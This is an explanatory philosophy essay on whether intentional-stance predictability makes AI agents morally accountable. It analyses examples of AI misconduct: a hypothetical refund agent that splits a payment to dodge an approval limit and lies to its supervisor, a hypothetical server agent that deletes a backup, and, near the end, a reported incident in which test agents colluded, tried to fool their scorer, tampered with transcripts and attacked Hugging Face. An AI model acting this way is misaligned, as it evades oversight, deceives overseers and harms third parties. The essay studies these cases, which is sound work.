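# Is the intentional stance enough to hold AI agents morally accountable?

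## The intentional stance and moral accountability: the basic ideas

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett described it in 1971, and his first example was a chess-playing computer. Being morally accountable for an act means being a fitting target of blame, sanction, or a demand for an answer because of it. Most adults are accountable for most of what they do, while infants and natural events such as landslides are not accountable at all.

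People often predict what an AI agent will do by asking what it knows and what it is trying to do. Some philosophers hold that anything reliably predictable in this way has beliefs and goals. Someone might go further and make the sufficiency claim, which is that being predictable from the intentional stance is also enough to make something morally accountable, and so open to blame when it does harm.

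### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how a person playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. A player who knows the program can work out the computer's reply to any move by following the program's instructions. Dennett called this the design stance. It requires knowing what each part is for, but not what it is made of, and it can be applied at several levels of detail, from strategy generators down to transistors and switches. The prediction is correct as long as every part works as designed. People take the design stance toward an alarm clock when they expect it to ring at the set hour without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

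From the physical stance, the computer's opponent would start with the machine's physical state and use the laws of nature to trace the incoming energy through the circuits until the machine printed its move, as computers did in 1971. Dennett thought this was possible in principle but pointless in practice, because no one could keep track of so many variables. The physical stance is most useful when something goes wrong. The opponent can use it to predict, for example, that the computer will not respond because it is unplugged or full of flood water.

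The best chess programs had by then become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent's best hope was to predict the computer's moves from the intentional stance, by working out what the best move would be. The opponent supposes that the computer has certain goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), keeps to the rules, and has certain information, including the position on the board and perhaps the fact that this particular opponent cannot see four moves ahead. The opponent then works out the most rational move given those goals and that information, and expects the computer to make it.

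In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) generalized the procedure. The predictor first decides to treat the thing as a rational agent. The next step is to work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what desires it ought to have on the same grounds. The predictor then expects it to act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises that assumption downward as mistakes appear.

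Predictions from the intentional stance are riskier than those from the design stance. Both fail if the machine breaks down, but intentional predictions also fail when the machine works as designed and the design is bad. They are also less precise. A typical chess position allows many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering, so the stance often narrows the options without identifying the move the machine will make.

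A person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it, without anything in the computer changing. Dennett defined an intentional system as any system whose behaviour someone can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He kept this definition separate from moral questions. He observed that people treat chess computers as intentional systems whether or not they think the machines are conscious or moral agents, and he thought it much easier to decide whether a machine can be an intentional system than whether it can be morally responsible. In *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), he argued that being an intentional system is necessary but not sufficient for being a person.

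### What successful prediction shows about beliefs

Philosophers disagree about whether a machine has beliefs if the intentional stance works on it. They give at least three answers, and the claim that the stance is enough to hold AI agents morally accountable looks rather different under each.

Interpretivism, also called interpretationism, is the view that to have beliefs and goals is to be interpretable as a rational agent that has them. In 1971 Dennett had not committed himself to this view. His definition did not say that intentional systems really have beliefs, and he did not mind whether people said the computer had beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots", because the predictions would be the same. By 1981 he had adopted interpretivism, writing that any system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest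 sense. To believe a particular thing is to be an intentional system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief.

Donald Davidson, the other leading interpretivist, gave language a central role. He imagined an interpreter who meets a being with a wholly unfamiliar language and tries to understand it by watching what the being does and says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains that, for Davidson, a being has beliefs if an interpreter could in principle succeed in this, which would involve ascribing beliefs and desires that make sense of its utterances.

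Dennett argued that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but how well it would work is an objective fact, so interpretivism does not make belief a matter of taste. He imagined Martian physicists who can predict every finger movement of a stockbroker as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. Countless other movements, by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Martians who do not notice this have missed a real pattern, however good their physics. Dennett allowed that the pattern has gaps. When people deceive themselves, for instance, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe.

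On the useful-fiction view, attributing beliefs to a system can help us predict its behavior even if it has no beliefs. One version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls hard instrumentalism, denies that beliefs exist but grants that talk of them is useful. Fictionalism, a close relative, likens attributing beliefs to storytelling. On either view, "the computer wants to protect its queen" may help an opponent win the game without being literally true. A softer instrumentalism holds that beliefs are about as real as the equator, which isn't a physical line, although it can be true that a country lies on it.

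Dennett's own position is hard to classify. The encyclopedia classifies a 1991 paper of his as soft instrumentalism. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote his 1987 sketch of an emerging consensus among interpretivists that there are, strictly speaking, no beliefs or desires, though nobody can do without the vocabulary. It is therefore safer to attribute interpretivism to the 1981 statement than to Dennett himself.

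According to representationalism, a system believes something when it contains an internal representation with that content and can use it to draw conclusions and choose means to ends. Jerry Fodor took these representations to be sentences in an inner "language of thought". Most philosophers of mind today accept the broad view, though not necessarily Fodor's version. If this view is right, behaviour is only evidence of belief. Someone taking the intentional stance can therefore attribute a belief to a system that has no such representation, or miss a belief that never shows in the system's behaviour.

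The encyclopedia describes Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States as a tax lawyer and football fan. He behaves like a normal human, but nobody knows what is in his head. An interpretivist can already say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points. A representationalist would first have to know more about what is going on inside him. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay for AI safety researchers, quotes a passage in which Dennett separates two claims he thought people conflated. The first is that the intentional stance picks out a real pattern in behaviour, and the second is that a roughly matching pattern in the brain produces it. He regarded the first as confirmed beyond doubt and the second as open.

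### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps and uses tools to act. Developers today usually build one around a language model, a neural network that produces text. Other software turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a web page, running a program or deleting a file, and returns the results to the model, which then produces the next step. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense.

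Suppose a company tells an AI agent to free up space on a server. The agent finds a very large file that no program has opened for months and deletes it. The file was the only backup of a customer's records. An engineer could have predicted the deletion from the intentional stance, because the agent had the goal of freeing space, had information that the file was large and idle, and had no information that anyone needed it.

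Computer scientists would call the agent autonomous, but the word has a different meaning in moral philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) points out that in computer science it tends to mean that a system can carry out complex tasks for long periods in unpredictable surroundings with no human in the loop. In moral philosophy, an autonomous person acts on thoughts and motives that are authentically her own and can control her behaviour. The server agent's autonomy in the first sense doesn't settle whether it is autonomous in the second.

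### Who is responsible, and in what sense

"Who is responsible for the lost backup?" can mean several things, and it may only be a question about causes. The agent deleted the file, so it is causally responsible for the loss, as a storm would be if it had flooded the server room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* warns against inferring moral responsibility from causal responsibility. A young child can cause an outcome without being morally responsible for it, and so can an adult who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect.

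The customer may want to know who has to pay. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm or put it right, and it can fall on someone who is not to blame. For example, an employer may owe damages for a delivery driver's carelessness without having been careless. Arguments about computing are often about liability. An Italian court convicted three Google executives over a YouTube video that showed students assaulting a disabled person, though a higher court later acquitted them. Critics of the verdict said that a platform could not realistically approve every upload. Others replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that it would be immoral to exempt Google from liability for damage that others suffered through its profitable business. This reply is about who should pay for the damage, and it does not depend on anyone at Google deserving blame.

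Gary Watson's 1996 paper "Two Faces of Responsibility" distinguished two kinds of moral responsibility, attributability and accountability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Moral Responsibility* treat the paper as the watershed for this distinction. An act is attributable to someone when it expresses who she is, in particular what she values and is prepared to pursue. In one of Watson's examples, a person betrays her own ideals by taking a dull, safe job over a riskier and more enriching one. The choice is attributable to her, and other people may fairly call it cowardly, but it does not follow that she owes anyone an account of it, since her choice of career may be nobody else's business. Accountability concerns what other people may demand of someone. According to the notes, theories of accountability tend to understand blame as a response to violations of the obligations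 that members of a moral community have to behave with minimal decency.

David Shoemaker argued in *Ethics* in 2011 that a complete theory also needs answerability. A person is answerable for an act when others can sensibly ask what she saw as reasons for doing it and expect her to defend that judgment. Some philosophers had treated answerability as the same thing as attributability. Shoemaker held that they are distinct, and that accountability differs from both because it exposes a person to blame and sanction as well as to a request for reasons.

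In the case of the deleted backup, an investigator might ask whether the deletion expressed something about the agent, such as a settled disregard for other people's data. She might also ask whether the agent can give the reasons it actually acted on, and whether anyone could rightly blame it. The sufficiency claim is about blame, and answering either of the other questions does not settle it.

### Blame and the conditions for it

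Much of the modern writing on blame goes back to P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment". Strawson described what he called the reactive attitudes, such as resentment, indignation and gratitude, with which people respond to the goodwill, ill will or indifference in one another's conduct. Having a hand stepped on by accident may hurt as much as having it stepped on out of contempt, but the contempt arouses a kind of resentment that the accident would not reasonably arouse. Strawson contrasted these attitudes with a detached one, in which one person regards another as something to manage or treat.

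The first condition usually given for blame is control. The person must have had some influence over what happened and must have acted freely. On this view, it does not make sense to blame someone if others forced them to act or if they could not have prevented the harm.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a free agent must have been able to do otherwise. Harry Frankfurt argued against this requirement in 1969 with a thought experiment. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and will interfere with his deliberation if Jones shows any sign of deciding against it. Jones decides to do it on his own, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Critics have questioned whether Jones lacks every alternative, but the example has led many philosophers to focus on what actually moves an agent to act. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza,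 for example, explain control largely through reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and to act differently when the reasons differ.

The next condition is knowledge. People tend to excuse someone who could not have known that an act would lead to harm. They also consider what she should have known, which changes with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself, when worms were new. It spread much faster than he had expected. It is debatable whether he was negligent then, but people would not accept the same excuse now.

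Many philosophers also require moral competence, a grasp of moral reasons. A small child may know that hitting hurts and be able to hold back, yet have little idea why another person's pain is a reason not to hit. Adults usually respond by teaching the child, and they do not resent the blow as they would one from another adult. Philosophers disagree about psychopaths, some of whom seem to know what society forbids and to control what they do, without seeing other people's suffering as any reason to stop. Some philosophers conclude that such a person is not a proper target of blame, while others think the indifference itself is enough to make resentment fitting.

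## The argument from predictability to accountability

The sufficiency claim is the conclusion of an argument with four premises:

1. Anything whose behaviour people can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent has beliefs and goals.
2. Anything that acts from its beliefs and goals acts intentionally.
3. Anything that intentionally does what it represents as forbidden or harmful is accountable for doing it.
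4. Some AI agents are reliably predictable in this way, including when they do things that they represent as forbidden or harmful.

If all four are true, those AI agents are accountable for those acts.

Premise 1 is interpretivism, which Dennett had adopted by 1981. Premise 2 is a common account of intentional action. Neither is about morality. Only premise 3 connects what a system does with what it deserves, so someone can accept the rest of the argument, reject premise 3, and conclude that AI agents act intentionally but are not fit to be blamed.

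Premise 4 has to mention forbidden or harmful acts because premise 3 applies only to such acts. People can predict a chess computer's moves from the intentional stance, but it never makes a move that its program represents as illegal, so the argument does not imply that it is accountable for anything.

### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. Its instructions tell it to settle complaints quickly, but to ask a human supervisor before refunding more than $200 per order. The payment software blocks only single payments above $200. A customer wants $340 back for a broken coffee machine, and approval usually takes a day. The agent pays the customer $170 and, a minute later, another $170 for the same order. When the supervisor later asks whether it split a refund to get around the limit, the agent falsely replies that the payments were for two unrelated complaints.

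An observer taking the intentional stance would say that the agent had the goal of settling the complaint quickly and believed that two small payments would go through where one large payment would not. To check this, she can predict what would happen in other cases. If the software blocked payments above $100, she would expect at least four payments. If the customer asked for $150, she would expect one. If such predictions keep coming true, premise 1 implies that the agent really has the goal and the belief. A representationalist would not accept this conclusion without knowing what happens inside the agent. Other critics of premise 1 say that it implies that far too many things have beliefs, or that the best interpretation of a system depends on who is interpreting it.

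According to premise 2, the agent split the payment intentionally. A faulty payment program might also have sent the money in two halves, but nobody would say that it did so to avoid the limit. But a desire can cause an act without making it intentional. A waiter who wants to spill soup on a rude customer may be so unnerved by the thought that his hand shakes and the soup spills. His desire caused the spill, but he did not spill the soup on purpose. Defenders of premise 2 therefore have to say that the beliefs and goals must guide the act, not just cause it.

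Other critics think that AI researchers call too many things agents. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Maud van Lier proposes reserving the word for systems that can act autonomously and can have things be "up to" them. Under her proposal, one would have to show that splitting the payment was up to the refund agent.

Under Premise 3, the agent is accountable if it represented the split as forbidden. The instructions applied the limit to the whole order, but a system can receive an instruction without taking it into account. The false reply is better evidence, because it would serve no purpose unless the supervisor was likely to object to the truth.

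Most of the moral objections are to premise 3. A system might register that a rule forbids something without grasping why the rule matters. Some philosophers think an accountable agent must also have beliefs about its own or other people's beliefs, or must have something to lose. Others think predicting and blaming are so different that success at predicting a system is little evidence that it can be blamed. Kenneth Einar Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, argues that it is irrational to praise or censure anything that is not conscious, because praise and censure make sense only for beings that can feel things like pride and shame.

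Premise 4 is an empirical claim, and an invented case cannot support it. *Can AI systems have free will?* (Christian List, 2025) discusses the worry that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different users or to differently worded prompts. If slightly rewording the complaint made the refund agent stop splitting payments, the goal the observer ascribed to it would be of little use for predicting its behavior. This objection could lose its force as developers build more consistent systems. Objections to the other three premises would apply even to a perfectly consistent agent.

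### Three versions of the claim

The argument as stated gives the bare version of the sufficiency claim, which requires only that an intentional system do something it represents as forbidden or harmful.

The moral version also requires that the system be best predicted by treating it as responding to moral reasons. Suppose the supervisor tells the refund agent that any amount above $200 per order comes out of a shop assistant's wages. If the agent then stops splitting payments, and nothing else has changed, there is some reason to predict its behaviour by ascribing concern for the assistant. If it stops only when the shop starts auditing split payments, we can predict its behaviour just as well by ascribing the goal of getting payments through without interference. The agent is accountable in both cases under the bare version, but under the moral version it is a candidate for blame only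 if it responds to the assistant's loss.

That agent need not always do the right thing. A clerk who usually cares about other people's losses but cheats on a busy afternoon is still open to blame. But the moral version has an awkward result. A thoroughly ruthless agent escapes blame because it never responds to moral reasons. Philosophers who think a psychopath's indifference is enough to make resentment fitting will prefer the bare version.

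*Moral Agency in Silico* (Porter, 2024) comes close to the moral version of the argument. It starts from Dennett's compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if earlier causes determine everything they do. It defines free will by what a system can do, and argues that responsiveness to reasons and value alignment matter for moral responsibility.

On the attitude version, being accountable just means being properly treated as accountable, and no further fact makes that treatment correct or incorrect. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, quotes a similar view from Mark Coeckelbergh, who wrote in 2009 that people hold one another responsible because of how they appear, without looking deep into one another's minds. Gudmunsen's example is Data, the android officer in *Star Trek*. Coeckelbergh and others who share his approach would count Data as a moral agent because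 his behaviour leads the crew to hold him responsible.

The word "properly" matters a lot here, because if the crew resented an automatic door for closing on someone's foot, they would be treating the door as accountable, but not properly. A defender of the attitude version has to explain how Data differs from the door. If the defender says that Data has beliefs and goals, or that he responds to moral reasons, then those facts make him accountable and the attitude version is no longer a separate position. If the defender says that blaming Data works well for the crew, the attitude version becomes a claim about the effects of blame.

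In 1976, Dennett raised a related worry about the concept of a person. He thought being a person was certainly something like being chic, where chic people are simply those who can get themselves considered chic by others who consider themselves chic. If there were nothing more to being a person, people would have to reconsider the importance they give the concept.

### The argument from other minds

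The best case for the sufficiency claim starts from how people judge one another. Suppose the supervisor catches a human clerk splitting a refund. She sees the two payments, hears his false explanation, and concludes without examining his brain that he knew about the limit and meant to get round it. If this evidence is good enough to hold the clerk accountable, anyone who refuses to hold the agent accountable on the same evidence needs to explain why.

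*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) is an early source for this kind of argument. In a passage that Gudmunsen quotes, Floridi and Sanders object that requiring mental states for moral agency presupposes a privileged access to them that "cannot be easily guaranteed in practice". John Danaher argued in 2020 that outward behaviour is the only workable basis for deciding whether something has moral status, that is, whether its interests count morally. He was not writing about blame, but the same reasoning applies if behaviour is also the only workable basis for assigning blame.

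Gudmunsen applies the argument to consciousness. Humans do not know whether other agents are conscious, so their judgments about who is a moral agent cannot depend on who is conscious. He concludes that consciousness cannot be a condition of moral agency.

The simpler of the two main replies is that people do know that other humans are conscious. Each person knows that she is conscious herself, other people have similar brains and a shared evolutionary history, and it would be strange if she alone had experiences. Gudmunsen accepts this reply and narrows his argument to non-humans, about which people have no comparable evidence. The narrower argument is easier to defend, but it loses much of the parity with humans, since he concedes that people have better grounds for ascribing consciousness to the clerk than to the refund agent, even when the two behave alike.

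The other reply is that something can be a condition of moral agency even if nobody can check whether it holds. Leonard Dung makes this point about moral status by comparing it with water, which would still be H2O if people could not test the chemical structure of most things. Gudmunsen rejects this reply because he thinks a condition that nobody can check is of little use in a concept that people have to apply. His objection is fair as a point about how the supervisor should decide, but less convincing as a point about desert, because she could follow the best available procedure and still blame something that did not deserve it.

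The argument works better for beliefs and goals than for consciousness. Gudmunsen points out that most theories explain these states by a system's history, constitution or structure, which people can investigate by ordinary means. The supervisor could ask engineers how the developers trained the refund agent, or what happens inside it when a payment exceeds the limit. He concludes that moral agents must have intentional states such as beliefs and goals, and that artificial systems can have them.

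Even so, the supervisor knows more about the clerk than his behaviour shows. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, accept that the behaviour of both humans and machines can be interpreted in many ways. They add that humans' shared physiology and course of development help them interpret one another, and that the risk of misunderstanding is much greater with AI agents. The supervisor can reasonably assume that the clerk's lie has roughly the same causes as her own lies. She can't assume this about the agent, so she would need to see much more of its behaviour before drawing the same conclusion.

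Defenders of the argument also point out that humans consist of mindless parts. In a 2003 passage that List quotes, Dennett describes a person as roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism, and concludes, "We are each made of mindless robots and nothing else". So the fact that the refund agent consists of code and circuits does not by itself show that it lacks beliefs. This removes an objection but gives no positive reason to ascribe a mind to the agent, since storms consist of mindless parts too.

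### Free will without responsibility

Many philosophers treat free will as a precondition of moral responsibility, and some recent work uses the intentional stance to argue that AI systems could have it. List gives three conditions, which he regards as jointly necessary and sufficient:

- **Intentional agency.** The system can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
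- **Alternative possibilities.** There are different courses of action that it could take.
- **Causal control.** Its beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of what it does.

For List, an intention makes the difference to an act if the agent would not have acted that way without the intention, and would do so again with the same intention in similar circumstances. The waiter with the shaking hand fails this test if he usually stays calm when he wants to spill something. The refund agent passes if it would have made a single payment without the aim of avoiding the limit, and if it splits payments for other customers when it has that aim.

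Alternative possibilities look harder to find in a computer, because a complete description of how its circuits are operating may allow only one next action. List replies that the relevant possibilities belong to a higher level of description. A description of only the refund agent's beliefs and goals leaves out most of the detail about its circuits, so it may be compatible with splitting the payment, asking the supervisor or refusing the refund. List also argues that explaining an act by an agent's goals assumes that the agent had options.

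List denies that free choices have to be hard to predict. If he is right, an argument for accountability can begin from predictability without ruling out free choice. He uses himself as an example. He dislikes alcohol and always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, so his friends can predict his order, but he still chooses it and could have chosen something else.

List is more cautious than the bare version of the argument. He treats successful prediction as evidence of agency rather than as what agency consists in, and he ascribes free will only where an explanation in terms of choice is clearly better than one without it.

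He also denies that free will is enough for moral responsibility. He treats free will as a descriptive notion that helps to explain behaviour, and responsibility as a normative one. Great apes plausibly meet his three conditions, but non-human animals largely lack the capacity for moral cognition that responsibility requires. He thinks AI systems with free will may eventually become candidates for moral responsibility. He therefore rejects premise 3 as it is understood in the bare version, because the refund agent could meet all three conditions without being able to think about right and wrong.

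*Artificial intelligence and free will* (Martela, 2025) applies List's conditions to existing technology and concludes that agents built on language models have "functional free will". List himself offers a framework and does not try to settle whether any current system has free will. He also avoids the phrase "functional free will" because it may suggest a lesser kind of free will.

According to Neuroscience News, Martela examined Voyager, an agent that plays the computer game Minecraft, and Spitenik, a fictional killer drone that he imagined as having the cognitive functions of present-day unmanned aircraft. He found that both met all three conditions. The Debrief quotes him as saying that people need to assume that the latest AI agents have free will in order to understand them and predict what they will do. This is close to the reasoning behind premise 1, but two cases are a narrow basis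 for a claim about a whole generation of agents, especially when one is fictional.

Martela's conclusion is about free will and does not by itself establish accountability. The headline of Aalto University's announcement of his study, *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, continues "we need to give it a moral compass". This suggests that a system can meet the three conditions for free will before anyone has given it a moral compass.

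### Moral agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders, by contrast, do not appeal to beliefs or goals. They defend a "mind-less morality", on which something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. To qualify, it must respond to stimuli by changing its state (interactivity), be able to change its state without a stimulus (autonomy), and be able to change the rules by which it changes state (adaptability).

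Whether something meets the criteria depends on what they call the level of abstraction, the set of features an observer chooses to describe. They then define morality as a threshold on those features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. Suppose the shop sets the threshold at $200. The refund agent has done nothing wrong if the shop records only the size of each payment, but it has violated the threshold if the shop adds up the payments for each order.

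We can call the refund agent evil in this sense without blaming it. Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility, so an agent can be the source of an evil act, and in that sense accountable, without being responsible for it. The sufficiency claim is about whether the agent is a fitting target of blame, and their argument does not show that it is. They also do not rely on premise 1, because their moral agents need not have beliefs.

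*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* objects that the choice of level can hide the designer's responsibility. It compares a user's view of an artificial agent with its designer's view, in a case where a table controls what the agent does. If the agent cannot modify the table, someone who takes the designer's view can see that it is not a moral agent and that the designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. The shop's customers might see the refund agent as making its own decisions, but an engineer who knew that its controlling rules never changed would blame whoever wrote them.

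### How close anyone comes to the bare version

None of these writers holds the bare version. Dennett comes closest on premise 1, but he denied that being an intentional system is enough to make something a person, let alone an accountable one. He thought that to be responsible for an act, someone must have been aware of it under the relevant description. The refund agent would have to be aware that it was splitting a refund to get round the limit, not just that it was making two payments. Without that awareness, it could not give its reasons for splitting the refund, and nobody could argue it out of them.

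Gudmunsen agrees that artificial systems can have beliefs and goals, and he does not require moral agents to be conscious. But he thinks they must respond adequately to moral reasons and be autonomous, and he argued in 2023 that no artificial agent yet met both conditions. His main reasons are that some systems give morally acceptable answers only by deferring to other people's moral judgment, and that systems that humans have designed generally lack the autonomy that responsibility requires. AI agents have become far more capable since 2023, but these reasons don't depend on how capable a system is, so a more capable refund agent could still have both defects.

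Chai and Railton's requirements for holding AI agents accountable come closest to the bare version. They compare AI agents with corporations, which courts and regulators can fine, break up or declare bankrupt even though corporations have no unified psyche or moral emotions. In their view, it is enough that an agent can pursue goals, cooperate, follow or violate norms, and respond to benefits and harms. But they are discussing legal regulation, and a fine can be a sensible way to control a company whether or not it deserves blame. They also require sensitivity to incentives, which the bare version does not. The refund agent would meet this condition only if the prospect of a penalty changed how it handled refunds.

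## How far the intentional stance works on current AI agents

One correct prediction is weak evidence for premise 4. Someone who expects the refund agent to split a $340 payment may simply have watched it split a $300 payment the day before. To support the premise, ascribing a goal to the agent should also let her predict what it will do when a customer words the complaint differently, or when the shop gives it a job it has never done, such as booking couriers on a fixed budget.

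Ascribing goals and beliefs to an agent also has to explain its behaviour better than rival descriptions do. If a rule such as "make two payments whenever a request exceeds the limit and the customer sounds angry" predicts the behaviour just as well, ascribing goals and beliefs adds nothing. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) attributes this requirement to interpretivists like Dennett, who hold that a system has beliefs only if ascribing them explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact.

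Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to give its owner a false belief, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. One test is whether it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it does, it has probably just learned a habit.

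The same question arises for a language model that developers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice. Alice could predict its next answer by supposing it wants to mislead her. But the rule "wrong answers for Alice" is simpler, and it also predicts that the wrong answers will continue after she shows she knows the right ones.

### Agents with written goals

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that interpretivism implies that agents built on language models have beliefs and desires. Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues placed in a simulated town called Smallville in 2023. Each agent starts with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. A program records the agent's observations, and a language model uses the most important ones to write a plan for each day.

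One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident of the town, invited them all, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that little would unify these conversations without the goal of a party.

This is a good explanation, but it came after the event and covers a single episode. The goal was also in the agent's file in plain English, so nobody had to infer it from behaviour. The refund agent is a harder case because nobody wrote down a goal of getting round the limit. An observer would have to infer that goal from the agent's behaviour, and the Smallville example doesn't show how well she would do that.

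People who work with language models ascribe beliefs to them all the time. Smith and colleagues describe a programmer who notices that Gemini, Google's language model, is confused because it "thinks" he is using one software tool when he is using another. He corrects the prompt and tries again. They say such ascriptions take no effort and often yield valuable predictions.

### Beliefs that change with the prompt

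Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind are nonetheless pessimistic about harder cases. They asked how to test a deception detector, a tool that flags when an AI system is trying to mislead people. The test needs clear examples of deception, and researchers can't label an example as deceptive without knowing what the model believed and wanted. Smith and colleagues adopt Dennett's undemanding account of belief, but they conclude that even on this account, language models' beliefs are less stable than those of humans or animals and depend far more on context.

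Smith and colleagues take some of their evidence from MASK, a set of prompts that other researchers wrote to measure how readily models lie. In one prompt, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, which contradicted the prompt. It also described its ramrod posture and unflinching gaze, as a novelist might. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model "believed" it was in this situation.

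Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see prompts like those in MASK in real use. All except Gemma, a smaller model, rated most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than a control set from real users. When asked to guess the job of each prompt's author, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered "AI safety researcher" for MASK but seldom for the control set. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have raised doubts that the models would not otherwise have had.

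In another experiment, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model. Gemini kept answering as Qwen unless they gave it convincing evidence or very forceful prompts to the contrary. This persistence disappeared when they wrote "Pretend you are Qwen" instead. In the MASK scenes, by contrast, telling the model that it could stop role-playing and asking it about itself almost always made it answer as Gemini again. They conclude that the first Qwen prompt may really have changed what Gemini believed about itself, while the MASK prompts only made it play a role.

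These results are a problem for an observer who learns what a model believes in one conversation and relies on it in the next. They are less of a problem for an observer who can see the prompt. The model's beliefs seemed to change only when the prompt was plausible, which is roughly what she would expect of a rational agent with little other evidence about its situation. Smith and colleagues report no comparable experiments on people, so their comparison with human beliefs rests on general knowledge. Their experiments are case studies of a few Google models from 2025.

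An observer who knows what an agent wants can often infer what it believes from what it does. This works with animals because observers can usually assume that the animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate. Nobody has a comparable list of goals for language models, so an observer has to guess the goal and the belief together, and several combinations may explain the same act.

Smith and colleagues discuss a prompt in which a user asks a multiple-choice question, tells the model to reply with one letter, and adds that the right answer will help him build a weapon. Gemma gave a wrong letter, but often went on to tell the user that it was deliberately trying to disrupt his plan. Smith and colleagues think it more likely that Gemma wanted both to refuse and to obey the instruction to reply with one letter than that it wanted to deceive him. They allow that it may have wanted to deceive him and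 been unable to leave out the disclaimer.

They suggest that systems that act may be easier to interpret than systems that only talk, because an act can contradict an assertion. The refund agent told its supervisor that the two payments were unrelated, but the payment records showed the same order number for both. When a chatbot contradicts itself, an observer has only two conflicting statements and may be unable to tell which one reflects its belief.

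### Motives in the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI tested tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI systems find and exploit software weaknesses. Each agent had to use one specified weakness to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves a break-in, from a practice target. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared board. About 700 of those took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

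OpenAI then gave three outside investigators access to about 1,300 transcripts. These included each agent's chain of thought, the text a model produces as it works through a problem. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain what the agents did largely by ascribing beliefs and goals to them.

On their account, the agents wanted to pass their tasks, but many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that nobody can break into 30–40% of the targets using the specified weakness. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and they attacked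 Hugging Face mainly hoping to find out how it worked.

This belief was false. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI did not check the transcripts, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated. But the belief was sensible, because OpenAI's instructions warned the agents against other methods and the agents had read a paper about ExploitGym that seemed to describe such a check. An observer taking the intentional stance would have ascribed this belief to them.

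The false belief makes the incident a good test of the intentional stance. An observer who knew only that the agents wanted to pass, and how OpenAI actually scored them, would have expected them to submit the flags and stop. An observer who also ascribed the false belief would have expected several things that Wijk and colleagues found in the transcripts:

- Agents warned newcomers not to look at the calculated flags, so that the flags would not appear in their transcripts.
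- At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% succeeded in small tests.
- Agents that had already seen their flag were easier to recruit for experiments that might end their own run, because they thought they had little left to lose.

The explanation is weaker for how the runs ended. Wijk and colleagues did not look closely at what agents submitted when their time ran out, and many runs stopped abruptly on 12 July, probably because something external shut them down. The investigators also could not test whether an agent would submit the flag if told that nobody would read its transcript, because OpenAI had deactivated the model behind most of the attack and they had no access to it.

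To study motives more closely, Wijk and colleagues had AI systems read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The AI systems, which could identify several motives per agent, found an interest in the scorer in 97 transcripts, an interest in solutions or in records of earlier attempts in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. When they had to pick one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%.

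Hugging Face interpreted the attack differently. After reviewing about 17,600 of the attackers' actions in its logs, it concluded that the aim was to steal the test solutions, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026). An agent that thinks its task has no solution has no reason to look for one, but it could still use information about the scorer. Many of the agents were very confident that their tasks were impossible, which favours Wijk and colleagues' reading, though they admit that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

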